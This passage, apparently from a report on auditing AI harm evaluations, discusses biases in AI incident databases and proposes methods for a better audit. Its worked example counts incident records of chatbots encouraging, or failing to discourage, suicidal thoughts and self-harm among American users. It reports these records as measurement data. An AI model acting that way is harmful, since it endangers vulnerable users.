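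AI incident databases also overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors. The databases' detail is limited as well. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), they mostly hold general information from public reports and voluntary submissions, which is enough to sort incidents into broad classes.

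Changes in a count over time are hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, describes two opposite biases in the AI Incident Database. When AI attracts more public attention, people report more incidents even if AI has become no more dangerous. As AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering incidents they would once have reported. The proposal treats the second bias as probably much larger, but nobody can measure it directly.

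A raw count of AI incidents might rise because people report more of the incidents that occur, because more people use AI, or because each use becomes more likely to cause harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates these three reasons, which a raw count combines.

Incidents, like evaluations, differ in size. The team searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. The 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few of them summarised large numbers of users. The number of entries rose sixfold and the number of cases rose at least five thousandfold, but neither increase measures how much more dangerous the chatbots had become.

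New laws are unlikely to correct these biases soon. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement for authorities to combine the reports or share them publicly. California's law covers catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of developers, and it doesn't require public disclosure either.

Incident records can reveal harms that evaluators have overlooked, so a harm with many incidents and no evaluations deserves attention. They are less useful for ranking harms by frequency, because a harm with few recorded incidents may be rare, slow to develop or mostly unreported.

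### What a better audit would record

The AI Risk Repository's search is a useful model for an audit of evaluations, which could add search terms from economists, psychologists and media researchers. For the repository, Slattery and colleagues published their plan before they began, screened 7,945 of 17,288 records with the help of machine learning, and stopped according to rules for judging when further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant. They also disclosed two exclusion rules they added later. Experts then suggested another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified.

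Two teams could also search separately and compare their lists to estimate how many studies both had missed. If one found 100 studies of users and society, the other found 80, and 40 were on both lists, a standard estimate would put the total at 100 × 80 ÷ 40, or 200. The teams would have found 140 different studies between them, so about 60 would probably be missing. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to miss studies from the same fields, so they would need to search in different ways.

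The audit should record the severity of the harm each evaluation concerns, so that a test for mild rudeness does not look equivalent to a test for help with a weapon. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database records neither the severity nor the likelihood of each risk. Rating severity involves judgement, so the audit should publish its scale and the reasons for each rating.

The audit should record the quality of each evaluation separately. For a study with volunteers, this would include the number of participants, whether there was a comparison group, and how long the researchers followed the participants. For a test of a model, it would include whether anyone has checked that the score measures the intended harm. The audit should also list the document in which each evaluation appeared, so that readers can count documents as well as individual evaluations.

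Reach means how many people the harm could affect. Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with a precise question that specifies the people at risk, what exposes them, the event to count and the period. For example, of the conversations in which American users seek help with suicidal thoughts in a given year, in how many does a chatbot make things worse? An audit could use such questions to identify harms that affect many people but have few good evaluations. It should also note whether the people at risk use the system themselves, since Li and colleagues found that many of those harmed did not.

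At least two people should label every entry separately, and the audit should publish how often their labels matched before they discussed any differences. Some coders should come from outside the team that designed the categories, a check that Slattery and colleagues say their own taxonomies still need. Evaluations that fall between layers could have two labels, so readers can see how the shares change under each. Language models could speed up the labeling, but people would still need to check a sample, because *Whose Risks Count?* relied on such models for its labels and lists possible misinterpretation as a limitation.

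Finally, researchers should repeat the audit at fixed dates under the same rules. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals when the biases in the data stay the same. If a search finds only half of all labour studies each time, it might find 20 in one year and 40 two years later. Both totals would be far too low, but they would correctly show that the number of studies had doubled.
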